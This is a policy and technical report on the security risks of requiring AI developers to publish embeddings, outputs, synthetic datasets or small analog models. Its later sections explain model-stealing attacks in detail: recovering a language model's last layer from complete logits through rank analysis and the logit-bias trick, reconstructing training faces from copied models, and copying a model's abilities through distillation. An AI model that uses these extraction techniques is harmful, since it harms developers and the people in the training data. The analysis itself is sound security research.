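# Security tradeoffs of requiring AI developers to share model derivatives publicly

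## What would developers have to share, and who wants to require it?

A model derivative is anything people make with a trained AI model, other than the numbers that make up the model itself. The main kinds are embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text or image as a list of numbers; outputs, such as a chatbot's answers; and synthetic datasets, which are collections of examples written by a model. AI developers choose to publish some of this material and keep much of it private. A sharing mandate would remove that choice through a law, a licence condition or an order from a court or regulator. Supporters expect a mandate to benefit research, competition and public accountability. The objections are largely about security. Material that anyone can download might help people reconstruct the model, copy its abilities, including dangerous ones, or extract private and copyrighted text from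 its training data.

A model derivative is something that comes out of the development process. The similar term "derivative work" in copyright law means a new work that builds on an older one, and some of the proposals below depend on whether a model is a derivative work of the text or code that went into it.

### One sentence through a model

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The sentence "The kettle is hot." would probably become five tokens: "The", "kettle", "is", "hot" and the full stop. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and puts those lists through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well, and after that they normally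 stay fixed. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's help, but they are awkward to license. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) points out that weights are learned parameters, not source code, and that the open-source community has not agreed whether its standard licences can govern them.

Suppose the model has received only "The kettle is". It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities: the probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 4 for "hot", 3 for "on" and 1 for "red", the probabilities are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. The natural logarithms of those probabilities, called log-probabilities, are about −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35. Each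 is the original logit minus 4.35, so a person who has all the log-probabilities knows the logits except for a single constant added to all of them. A chat user normally sees only the word "hot".

An embedding is a single list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand long, that a model makes by condensing its internal lists for a whole sentence. "The kettle is hot" and "The water has just boiled" get lists that are close together, while a sentence about tax returns gets a more distant one, which is why search systems store embeddings of their documents. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text a model writes before it answers a question. If someone asks whether a toddler may pick up the kettle, for example, the model might write about metal, heat and burns before it answers "No". Developers may show users that text, summarise it or hide it. If a developer asks the same question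 about 50,000 household objects and saves the replies, the result is a synthetic dataset, which could be used to train another model or to stand in for data about real households.

### Licences that would follow the training data

Much of the pressure for compulsory release comes from the open-source software and open culture movements. Both have long used copyleft, a licensing method that lets anyone copy and change a work on condition that they pass on changed versions under the same terms. Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes standard licences for text, images and data, calls its version of this condition ShareAlike.

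How much of an AI system a developer would have to share under a copyleft licence depends on whether the licence is weak or strong. According to *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024), developers who build on someone else's data, model or training code under a weak licence must publish only the parts they have modified. Under a strong one, they arguably must publish the whole product: the model, the training code and any new data. The paper advises developers to be wary of strong copyleft, partly because it could require them to publish data that a different licence forbids them to publish.

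*The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a licence that would make the stronger reading explicit. The Contextual Copyleft AI licence would extend a programmer's terms for open-source code to any generative model trained on it. According to Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development*, the model would count as a derivative work, and its developer would have to make key information about the architecture and training data freely available. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this would give programmers more control, encourage open-source AI and discourage "open-washing", or advertising a model as open while withholding much of what would make it so. But they also think open-source AI carries a higher risk of misuse than ordinary open-source software, and that the licence strikes a fair balance only where other regulation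 deals with that risk.

The scheme has a legal weakness that its authors acknowledge. A copyright licence binds only people who need the copyright holder's permission. The DropTimes' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility* reports their view that the licence works under current law only if training on protected code is not fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about the AI company Anthropic's use of pirated books, an American court held that the training was fair use and left the downloading for trial, according to Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money*. The parties then settled for $1.5 billion. If other courts follow that ruling for code, a developer could ignore the new licence.

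The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the best-known copyleft licences, has asked for more than Shanklin and colleagues do. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, it urged Anthropic and other developers to give every user the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the source code. The foundation holds the copyright in a book that it and the publisher O'Reilly issued under a free licence, and it wrote that if it joined a suit like *Bartz* and won, it would "request user freedom as compensation". Developers now train on model-written text as well as human text, so a duty to publish complete training inputs would cover synthetic datasets, even if its drafters had only human work in mind.

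European law gives a different answer, and a more detailed one. Szkalej and Senftleben (2024), in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, a study from the University of Amsterdam, worked through what happens when a developer trains on material under a Creative Commons ShareAlike licence. The obligation attaches to "adapted material", which the licence defines as material that derives from the original and changes it in a way that requires the copyright holder's permission. For Szkalej and Senftleben the test is whether protected features of the original are still discernible in the result. They apply it at three points:

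- The trained model probably fails the test. It is a vast collection of numbers, and as long as those numbers hold no protected traces of the works, copyright gives the licensor no hold over it.
- A curated training dataset may well pass, since the works themselves are in it. Even if the curator's changes count as mere "technical modifications", which the licence treats separately, the ShareAlike terms still travel with the material.
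- The model's output often fails, because it may reflect only ideas, concepts or styles, and copyright protects none of these. An output that reproduces protected expression is another matter.

The answer about the model assumes that it holds no protected traces, which is an empirical claim. Models retain some training passages closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation, and the more a model memorises, the weaker that claim is.

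A further obstacle is that European law has exceptions that allow copying for text and data mining, and Creative Commons licences, by their own terms, do not apply where such an exception does. A developer whose training is covered by an exception therefore needs no licence and has no obligations under one. Rights holders can opt out of the general exception, and Szkalej and Senftleben see this as the only real route to a duty of release. A rights holder would first reserve the right to control training, then permit it by contract on condition that the developer share the resulting model on the same terms and require its customers to do the same with the outputs. *Generative AI and Creative Commons Licences* (2024), the journal version of the study, presents this as one of only two options for the Creative Commons community. The other is to let the exceptions prevail and accept that ShareAlike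 will matter little for AI.

The contractual route is weaker than it may look, because enforcement would depend on a chain of agreements. A person who obtained an output without entering into any of them would presumably owe nothing. The ordinary ShareAlike clause also does not force anyone to publish. It sets terms only for adapted material that people choose to share, so a company that keeps its curated dataset in-house does not trigger it. The Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* states that there is no legal certainty about how copyleft obligations carry over from training data to model outputs.

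### A small public copy of each large model

A 2025 proposal does not rely on copyright. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and two colleagues at the company Martian (2025) propose that regulators require any laboratory releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to also release a small "analog" of it. The analog would have between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the large model's parameters, the individual numbers among its weights. The laboratory would train it on the same data and then refine it by distillation, which means training it on the larger model's outputs. One to three months after deploying the large model, the laboratory would publish the analog's weights, documentation, training scripts or their equivalent, and a general description of the training data, all under a permissive open-source licence. Compliance would be voluntary for the first year. After that, regulators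 could fine a laboratory that failed to comply or suspend its future releases.

An analog is a set of weights, so strictly speaking it is not a model derivative. It is still relevant because distillation turns the large model's outputs into a form that anyone can run.

The case for the mandate rests on the claim that safety techniques developed on a small model also work on a large one. Upadhyay and three colleagues cite two main experiments, the first of which has one of the four as its lead author. In that experiment, researchers took a model of 0.5 billion parameters with a deliberately planted hidden trigger and found a steering vector, a set of numbers to add to the model's internal state, that suppressed the bad behaviour. They then converted the vector to fit the internal states of models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100 per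 cent to under 5. In the second experiment, vectors from models of 1 or 3 billion parameters worked about as well in a model of 8 billion as vectors made for that model.

These results are encouraging, but the larger models are at most eight times the size of the smaller ones. An analog at 0.5 to 5 per cent of the original's size would be 20 to 200 times smaller. Upadhyay and colleagues cite evidence that the geometry of token representations stays similar between 1 and 70 billion parameters. This makes transfer across larger size differences plausible, but does not test it. They also acknowledge that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale, in which case researchers could not study them in a small analog.

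They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1 per cent of a frontier training budget. Initial training accounts for $70,053 of the total. The estimate seems too low for what they propose, because it follows a published recipe for matching Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. The mandate calls for the frontier model's own training data, and there is likely to be far more of that. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be about 1 per cent of the budget, so cost is probably not the main objection.

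Security is a better reason to object to release. Before releasing an analog (a miniature of its large model), a laboratory would have to check that it does not help people extract the large model's capabilities or practise jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), but the proposal sets no standard for passing the check. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that openness does little commercial harm, and report that Meta's Llama models spread widely without measurable loss to Meta's paid service. The comparison is loose because Meta published Llama as a main product, not as a miniature of a more powerful model that it was selling.

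### Reciprocity without a duty

Creative Commons has not taken a strong position either way. In an April 2025 post, it argued that companies that benefit from freely shared knowledge should give something back, such as by giving credit, supporting open infrastructure or putting model weights into the commons. It also wrote that there should be no mandatory one-for-one exchange, and that the post was not about policy or law.

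Under Creative Commons' early proposal for "CC signals", the steward of a large collection could attach machine-readable requests to it. The four options are credit alone, or credit plus a contribution to the steward, a contribution to the wider ecosystem, or openness. To honour the openness request, a developer would have to build an AI system that meets a recognised definition of open, such as the Open Source AI Definition, which covers the weights, the code and detailed information about the data. Creative Commons accepts that the signals depend on willing participation and that their legal effect will vary with the country and with who applies them. The precedent is robots.txt, a file websites have long used to mark pages that automated crawlers should leave alone. Crawlers followed it for years, though imperfectly, with little legal compulsion.

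### Laws that require only descriptions

No law in force appears to require AI developers to publish embeddings, outputs or synthetic datasets. Courts and competition authorities can order a company to give data to particular parties, but that is not publication. So far, legislators have only required developers to provide descriptions. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation and summaries of training data. California's AB 2013, enacted in 2024 and in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation on their websites.

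California's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve items for a "high-level summary" of training datasets, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points (which can be a range), the presence of copyrighted material or personal information, and the dates of collection. Developers must state whether they used synthetic data and may explain its purpose. The section does not require them to share any training examples. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), OpenAI's summary sorts its data into broad groups such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

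xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, is challenging even that much disclosure in court. It argues that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment and takes its trade secrets, because even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that it wants only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026, a district judge refused to suspend the law. Popular AI reports that the federal appeals court heard argument on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief to the appeals court supporting disclosure on the ground that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems. If requiring a summary raises a serious trade-secret claim, requiring the datasets themselves would presumably raise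 a stronger one.

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to write disclosure rules for large general-purpose models. It would apply, for instance, to a provider with more than 10 million monthly users or one that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. These companies would have to publish a summary of their data sources, a broad description of the data's size and composition, test results on sensitive subjects and the computing power used, but they would not have to release any model derivatives. They could redact anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security if they briefly justified each redaction. Fully open-source models would be exempt. Members of both parties introduced the bill on 26 March 2026, and it went to the House Committee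 on Energy and Commerce, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

### A published file and a paid account

People can already get outputs from most commercial models, and often embeddings too, by opening an account. The developer can log, limit or refuse their requests and close their accounts. A mandate would add a file that anyone can download, and the security question is what difference that file would make.

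In one respect, a file gives an attacker less than the ability to query a model does, because it contains only what the publisher put into it. Someone reading a dataset about household objects cannot ask a follow-up question about nerve agents, or choose each question based on the last answer, as many attacks on models require. An analog model is the exception, because anyone who has its weights can ask it as many questions as they like without being monitored.

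In most other respects, a public file gives outsiders more than access through the developer's service does. It reaches people whom the developer has banned or never agreed to serve. No log records who studied it or why, and no rate limit slows them down. It may also contain data that customers cannot get through the service, such as the complete logits for every token or reasoning traces that the service hides. Once others have copied the file, the developer cannot recall it. A company that learns of a new attack on its service can change the service the same day, but a released file stays exposed to any technique invented later.

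Marginal risk takes all this into account. It is the expected harm if the release goes ahead minus the expected harm if it does not. The subtraction matters because the second quantity is rarely zero. In the example of the 50,000 answers about household objects, if any customer could collect the same answers for a modest fee, publishing them adds little beyond saving people money and giving them some anonymity. If the file also contains full logits, and the service returns only text, the release adds information that customers could not buy, and the marginal risk could be large even though every answer in the file is harmless.

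The baseline also depends on who would do the harm and who would suffer it. A published file may change almost nothing for a well-funded competitor with thousands of accounts, but it may be the only access available to someone the developer has banned. Suppose a model has memorised a private person's telephone number, which an elaborate prompt could extract. The number may stay private for years because nobody tries, but once it appears in a published set of outputs, anyone can find it with a text search.

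## Can released data be used to reconstruct a model's weights?

At worst for the developer, a published file could let readers calculate the model's weights. For some small models, this takes little more than school algebra. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated it on logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no answer from *d* input features. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the total *t* into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Anyone who sees the probability can reverse the last step to recover *t*. Each input then gives one linear equation, and *d* + 1 equations are enough to find the *d* weights and the constant. On the datasets tested in the paper, this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and cost less than ten cents at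 Google's prices.

Random inputs sent in a single batch worked, so a published table of inputs and probabilities would have served as well as an account with the service. The approach also worked on a small neural network with 2,225 unknown weights, where 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. Extraction took up to 100 times as many queries when the model returned only its final answer, without a probability. For decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of branching tests, the attacker had to choose each input based on earlier answers, and a fixed file does not allow that.

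A copy of a model can also expose the people in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy a face-recognition model, then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people whose photographs had trained the original.

### What counts as a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski et al., 2019) distinguishes four goals for an attacker trying to copy a model. An exact copy has the same weights as the original. A functionally equivalent copy may have different weights but gives the same output for every input. A high-fidelity copy agrees with the original on the inputs the attacker cares about, including where the original is wrong, and a copy with high task accuracy only has to perform the task as well as the original. Attackers usually pursue the last two goals by training a substitute on the original's outputs,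 and the substitute can reproduce much of the original's behaviour without revealing any of its weights.

An attacker cannot determine an ordinary neural network's exact weights from its outputs alone, because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. For example, if a unit inside the network adds up its inputs and passes on the total only when it is positive, doubling all the weights leading into that unit and halving all those leading out doesn't change the network's outputs. Changing the order of the units doesn't either. At best, an attacker can find one of the many equivalent networks, which for most purposes would be just as useful as the original.

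Copying a network by querying it can be very hard. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks that output zero on all but a minute fraction of their inputs, so an attacker might need an enormous number of queries to find a nonzero output. They designed these networks to be difficult, so the result does not show that ordinary networks are equally hard to copy. The same paper presents a practical attack that recovers the weights of real two-layer networks, up to unavoidable ambiguities.

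### Why complete logits expose the last layer

A language model has many layers, but its last step is a single matrix multiplication. The earlier layers condense the text so far into a hidden vector *h*, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's hidden size. The last layer is a matrix *W* with one row of *d* weights for each of the *v* tokens in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in *h* by the matching weight in that token's row and adds up the results. The full list of logits is *Wh*.

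A typical model has a hidden size of a few thousand and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens or more, so its logits vary much less freely than their number suggests. A toy model with five tokens and a hidden size of 2 shows the consequence:

| Token | Row of *W* | Logit for prompt A, *h* = (2, 1) | Logit for prompt B, *h* = (1, 3) | Logit for prompt C, *h* = (4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
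| on | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| red | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| off | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| new | (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

An outsider with the complete logits sees only the last three columns. Column C equals column A plus twice column B. Every pair of numbers is some mixture of (2, 1) and (1, 3), so the column for any further prompt is the same mixture of columns A and B. The number of independent columns, called the rank, therefore never exceeds 2, and the outsider learns the hidden size from it.

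The columns also reveal *W*, up to a linear transformation. Columns A and B side by side give each token a pair of numbers: (2, 1) for "hot", (1, 3) for "on", (3, 4) for "red", (3, −1) for "off" and (−1, 2) for "new". Each pair is the token's true row multiplied by the same unknown 2 × 2 matrix. The multiplication preserves relationships between tokens, so the row for "red" is the sum of the rows for "hot" and "on" in both the true matrix and the recovered pairs. The outsider cannot tell which 2 × 2 matrix to undo, because a model with a different *W* and suitably adjusted earlier layers would produce identical logits.

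Log-probabilities reveal nearly as much as logits, because subtracting the average from each column removes the constant that separates the two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) prove in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that the resulting lists also have a rank of at most *d*. Customers' software sends requests to a model through an API, or application programming interface.

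### The attacks of 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues first tried the method on six open models, the largest with 65 billion weights, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Because of rounding errors, the surplus columns are never perfect mixtures of the others, so the researchers measured how much each independent direction contributed and looked for the point where the contributions fell almost to zero. The number of directions before that drop was within one of the true hidden size for five of the models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

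Carlini and colleagues then attacked five commercial models with OpenAI's permission. The API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers used the bias to lift four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with the token that was already the most likely, and subtracted the bias. Doing this for the whole vocabulary gave them every token's logit relative to that of the most likely token for one prompt. They repeated the process for thousands of prompts.

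"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20. It showed that the hidden size was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The attack also revealed the hidden sizes of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked the researchers not to publish. The researchers did not extract the last layer of either version, but they estimated that the queries would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

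Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness independently. They measured a rank of between 4,600 and 4,650 from nearly 6,000 of gpt-3.5-turbo's probability lists. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would raise the measured rank. They then inferred from the hidden size that the model used around 7 billion weights at a time. Both estimates assume that the model follows common design choices, so they are loose, especially the second.

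Finlayson and colleagues were less worried about the leak than Carlini and colleagues were. The set of logit lists a model can produce works as a signature, and it changed even between successive saved versions of the same model during training. Customers could therefore use it to detect an unannounced update or catch a company selling someone else's open model as its own. Finlayson and colleagues thought these benefits outweighed the harm to developers, since a competitor cannot improve its own model just by knowing another's hidden size.

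### How much of the model is in the last layer?

A model with 70 billion weights, a hidden size of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 1.05 billion weights (8,192 × 128,000) in its last layer, or 1.5 per cent of the total. Even in that layer, the unknown transformation leaves 67 million numbers undetermined. Someone who had only the last layer could not run the model, because the weights that turn a prompt into a hidden vector are all in the other 98.5 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer.

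However, very little published material would be enough to expose it. The model produces a new list of logits at every token, so 20 answers of 500 tokens each, published with complete logits, would supply 10,000 lists. Only 8,192 are needed, provided the answers are varied enough.

A larger file might also narrow down the unknown transformation. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which places all the vectors on a sphere and the resulting logits on a high-dimensional ellipse. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) fitted that ellipse for a model with one million weights and a hidden size *d* of 64, and accurately recovered the layer's finer parameters. They consider this infeasible for commercial models, because the number of queries needed to collect the data through an API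 grows roughly with the cube of *d*, and the fitting time grows with its sixth power.

A published file could remove the first of those obstacles. The fit needs a number of logit lists proportional to *d*². For a hidden size of 8,192, that means tens of millions, which is about the number of tokens in a dataset of 50,000 long answers. For the second obstacle, the amount of computation, 8,192 to the sixth power is about 3 × 10²³ operations, some 300 times less than the 10²⁶ that the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives uses as a threshold for large models. This comparison ignores constant factors, memory and rounding errors, any of which could make the calculation impractical. Still, the barrier may be expense, and it protects only the finer details of the same 1.5 per cent.

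### What different files would reveal

The risk to the weights depends mainly on which numbers accompany the text. Plain text contains no logits, so the rank argument does not apply to it. Carlini and colleagues found ways to recover logits from an API that returned only text, but they worked by adjusting the bias on a token until the model's choice changed, which someone reading a released file cannot do. No known method recovers a large language model's weights from a fixed collection of its answers.

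Publishing the top few log-probabilities for each token does little to help someone reconstruct a model's weights. If a file lists the 20 highest, each new token adds 20 known numbers but also a new hidden vector with thousands of unknown ones. The unknowns outnumber the equations however long the file is, so the data cannot determine the model's final layer. Five log-probabilities were enough in 2024 only because customers could use the logit bias setting to choose which five they saw.

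The few highest logits may also reveal information about a model's input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that a predictor using the 20 highest logits could identify, better than chance, attributes of the input that nobody had asked the model about. As few as 100 examples were enough to train the predictor. A publisher who removed sensitive prompts from a file but left the logits in might therefore disclose something about those prompts.

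The risk comes from releasing complete log-probabilities, and deleting the numbers while keeping the order of the tokens does not fully remove it. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that complete rankings of the vocabulary by likelihood are enough to recover the last layer approximately. Cutting the ranking off early enough prevents this, and a ranking short enough to protect the layer can still be long enough to identify the model. Such a ranking may still contain thousands of tokens. To distinguish the 8-billion-weight Olmo 3 from its instruction-trained version, the researchers needed the top 2,481 tokens out of 100,352.

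Finlayson and colleagues write that APIs offering token probabilities have become increasingly rare, presumably because of attacks like these. A rule requiring developers to release complete log-probabilities would make public again the information they withdrew after 2024, but one that covered only text would not increase the risk of exact extraction.

### Copying the behaviour without the weights

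An attacker who can reliably learn a model's entire behaviour may not need its weights. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, prove that this is possible for low-rank models. A model's behaviour can be written as a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of that continuation given that beginning. The model is low-rank if every row is a mixture of a small number of reference rows. Liu and Moitra's algorithm finds suitable reference beginnings, learns how the mixture changes as each token is added, and corrects the result at every step so that errors do not multiply. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text.

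The algorithm is guaranteed to work only if someone can choose the beginning of a text and ask the model to continue it. Even simple low-rank models can encode a "noisy parity" problem, in which an unknown subset of bits determines another bit and a fraction of the answers are wrong. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method can solve this problem from random samples. In theory, then, releasing a file of random outputs is safer than letting people query the model. But this applies to the worst case, and natural language may be much easier to learn than noisy parity.

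Real language models fit the theory only roughly. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty built a similar table from logits and found that low-rank tables approximated it well across a range of open models. Their *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm for learning models with this approximate structure, again by choosing queries and seeing complete logits. Its guarantee requires the approximation error to shrink quickly as the rank rises. In the model they measured, the error fell with roughly the tenth root of the rank, so halving it would take a rank about a thousand times higher. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on a tiny model trained on children's stories, produced text that did not always make sense, such as a baby bear who "still soundly looked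 down the newspaper".

Training a substitute on ordinary answers has no such guarantee but works much better in practice. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compares six such attacks, none of which recovers any weights. Each used 1,000 queries to a Llama model with 70 billion weights to train one with 8 billion. The trained models' average accuracy on six tests ranged from 55.8 to 61.1 per cent. The simplest attack, which trains on answers to a fixed pool of questions, matched the best, and a published dataset would support it. The smaller model was already capable before the experiment, so the scores do not measure how much the attacks improved it.

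The benchmark also covers ten defences, and its results should discourage a publisher from relying on any of them:

- Three defences look for suspicious queries. They are irrelevant to a file, and even on a live service they mostly failed to distinguish the fixed pool of questions from normal traffic.
- Three alter the answers to make them worse training material. One of these, ADS, hampered an attack that writes its own follow-up questions but had little effect on the fixed-pool attack. Another, Trace Rewriting, was more consistent, though the damage was modest.
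- Three hide a statistical mark in the answers that a substitute should inherit. The marks often failed to show up in the trained substitute.
- One compares a suspect model with the original after training. It did not consistently rank copies above unrelated models.

Attackers could weaken a mark that survived by translating the marked answers into French and back before training. This brought one detector's score closer to that of an unmarked model, but it also reduced the substitute's accuracy from 58 to under 49 per cent. Liu and colleagues ran these tests on open models in a laboratory, as is common in the field. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of AI services and found that researchers test defences on production systems less than half as often as they test attacks on them.

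### What remains out of reach

Nobody has published a method for recovering the layers beneath the last one in a large language model. The last layer is vulnerable because it only multiplies and adds. The layers below it apply non-linear operations between their multiplications, so their weights do not appear as a simple pattern in the logits, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover them. Earlier methods that recover several layers work on small networks whose inputs are continuous numbers, where an attacker can change an input very slightly and measure how the output changes. A language model's inputs are discrete tokens, which an attacker cannot change by such small amounts. The model also contains components that those methods cannot handle, such as attention, which combines information from different parts of a text.

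These reasons explain why known methods fail, but they don't prove that no method could succeed. For example, an attacker might be able to determine the unknown transformation of the last layer because developers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, which limits the values it can take. Of all the matrices that fit the published logits, perhaps only the true one consists entirely of permitted values. Finding it is NP-hard in general, which means that no one knows an efficient method that works in every case, but Carlini and colleagues point out that particular cases may be easier.

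## How much of a model's ability can be copied by training on its outputs?

Distillation, the usual way to copy a model's behaviour without its weights, trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes this as a cheap way to pass skills from a large model to a smaller one with little loss of performance. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" for the systematic use of a model's outputs or reasoning without permission, though the training is the same.

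### How a student learns from a teacher

The classic form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean made it popular in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). At each position in a text, the teacher gives token *i* a probability *p*ᵢ and the student gives it *q*ᵢ. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which at each position is

*L* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ

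Suppose the text so far is "The kettle is". The teacher gives "hot", "on" and "red" probabilities of 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent, while an untrained student gives them 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The student's loss is about 0.858, and it would reach its minimum of 0.714 if the student's probabilities equalled the teacher's. Each training step changes the student's logits in proportion to *p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ, the teacher's probability minus the student's. Here it raises the logit for "hot" and lowers the one for "red" substantially, and lowers the one for "on" slightly.

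A student model can also learn from the probabilities a teacher model gives to wrong answers. Hinton and colleagues used a teacher's probabilities to train a student to recognise handwritten digits, but removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one number in the student, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

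A published file supports this method if it includes probabilities, even just the few highest for each token. A rule that let developers publish only those few would protect the model's last layer, as the earlier attacks on logits show, but would still help people distil the model. In a newer variant, the teacher scores text that the student has just written. This requires the teacher to be running, so a fixed file does not support it.

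Most distillers have only the teacher's text. They train the student to predict the token the teacher wrote, so the loss for "hot" is −ln *q*("hot"). If the teacher answered the same prompt many times, "hot" would appear in about 70.5 per cent of the answers, and the average loss would equal the formula above. The student can therefore learn the same thing from any file of prompts and answers as from the probabilities, though the text is noisier and more examples are needed.

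Reasoning traces are better training data than final answers alone because they show the work. A student model trained only on the answer to a competition problem, such as 204, has almost nothing to imitate. A trace of several thousand tokens gives it examples of choosing an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again, and it trains on every token. A static file of traces is as good for this purpose as a live service.

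The teacher can also score several of the student's answers to a question, and reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A file of published outputs can't score new answers. However, a developer could train a separate grading model on published scores, or do reinforcement learning without a teacher by using published problems whose answers a computer can check.

### From imitated style to copied skill

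In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), the first careful study of distillation from a commercial chatbot, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the trained models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models hardly improved on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily. They copied ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure but still got facts wrong. Starting from a better base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

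Those student models were weak by later standards and were trained on ordinary answers. In 2025, several groups trained stronger base models on reasoning traces and got very different results.

*s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on just 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 26.7 to 56.7 per cent. Part of the gain came from making the model keep reasoning when it would otherwise stop; without this, it scored 50 per cent. The AIME has 30 questions, so the model went from 8 correct answers to 17, and differences of one or two questions mean little.

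The choice of examples seems to have mattered. The researchers picked their 1,000 problems from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Training on these gave 15 correct answers without the trick, compared with 11 for 1,000 random problems from the pool and 16 for the whole pool. Anyone can select examples this way from a public dataset, and take as long as they like.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried distillation on a larger scale when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of which included reasoning. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1, which has 671 billion parameters. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same 32-billion-parameter base model, it scored 47 per cent.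 A small developer would therefore gain more from good reasoning examples than from this costly training method.

*OpenThoughts* (2025), by Guha, Marten and colleagues, tested how the choice of training data affects the student model, using more than 1,000 controlled comparisons. Training on the resulting set of 1.2 million examples brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 53 per cent on the 2025 AIME, about 15 points above DeepSeek's own student of that size. The best teacher was QwQ-32B, an openly released Qwen model, even though DeepSeek's R1 scored higher on the tests. A stronger model is not always a better teacher, which makes it harder to judge a dataset's danger by the ability of the model that generated it.

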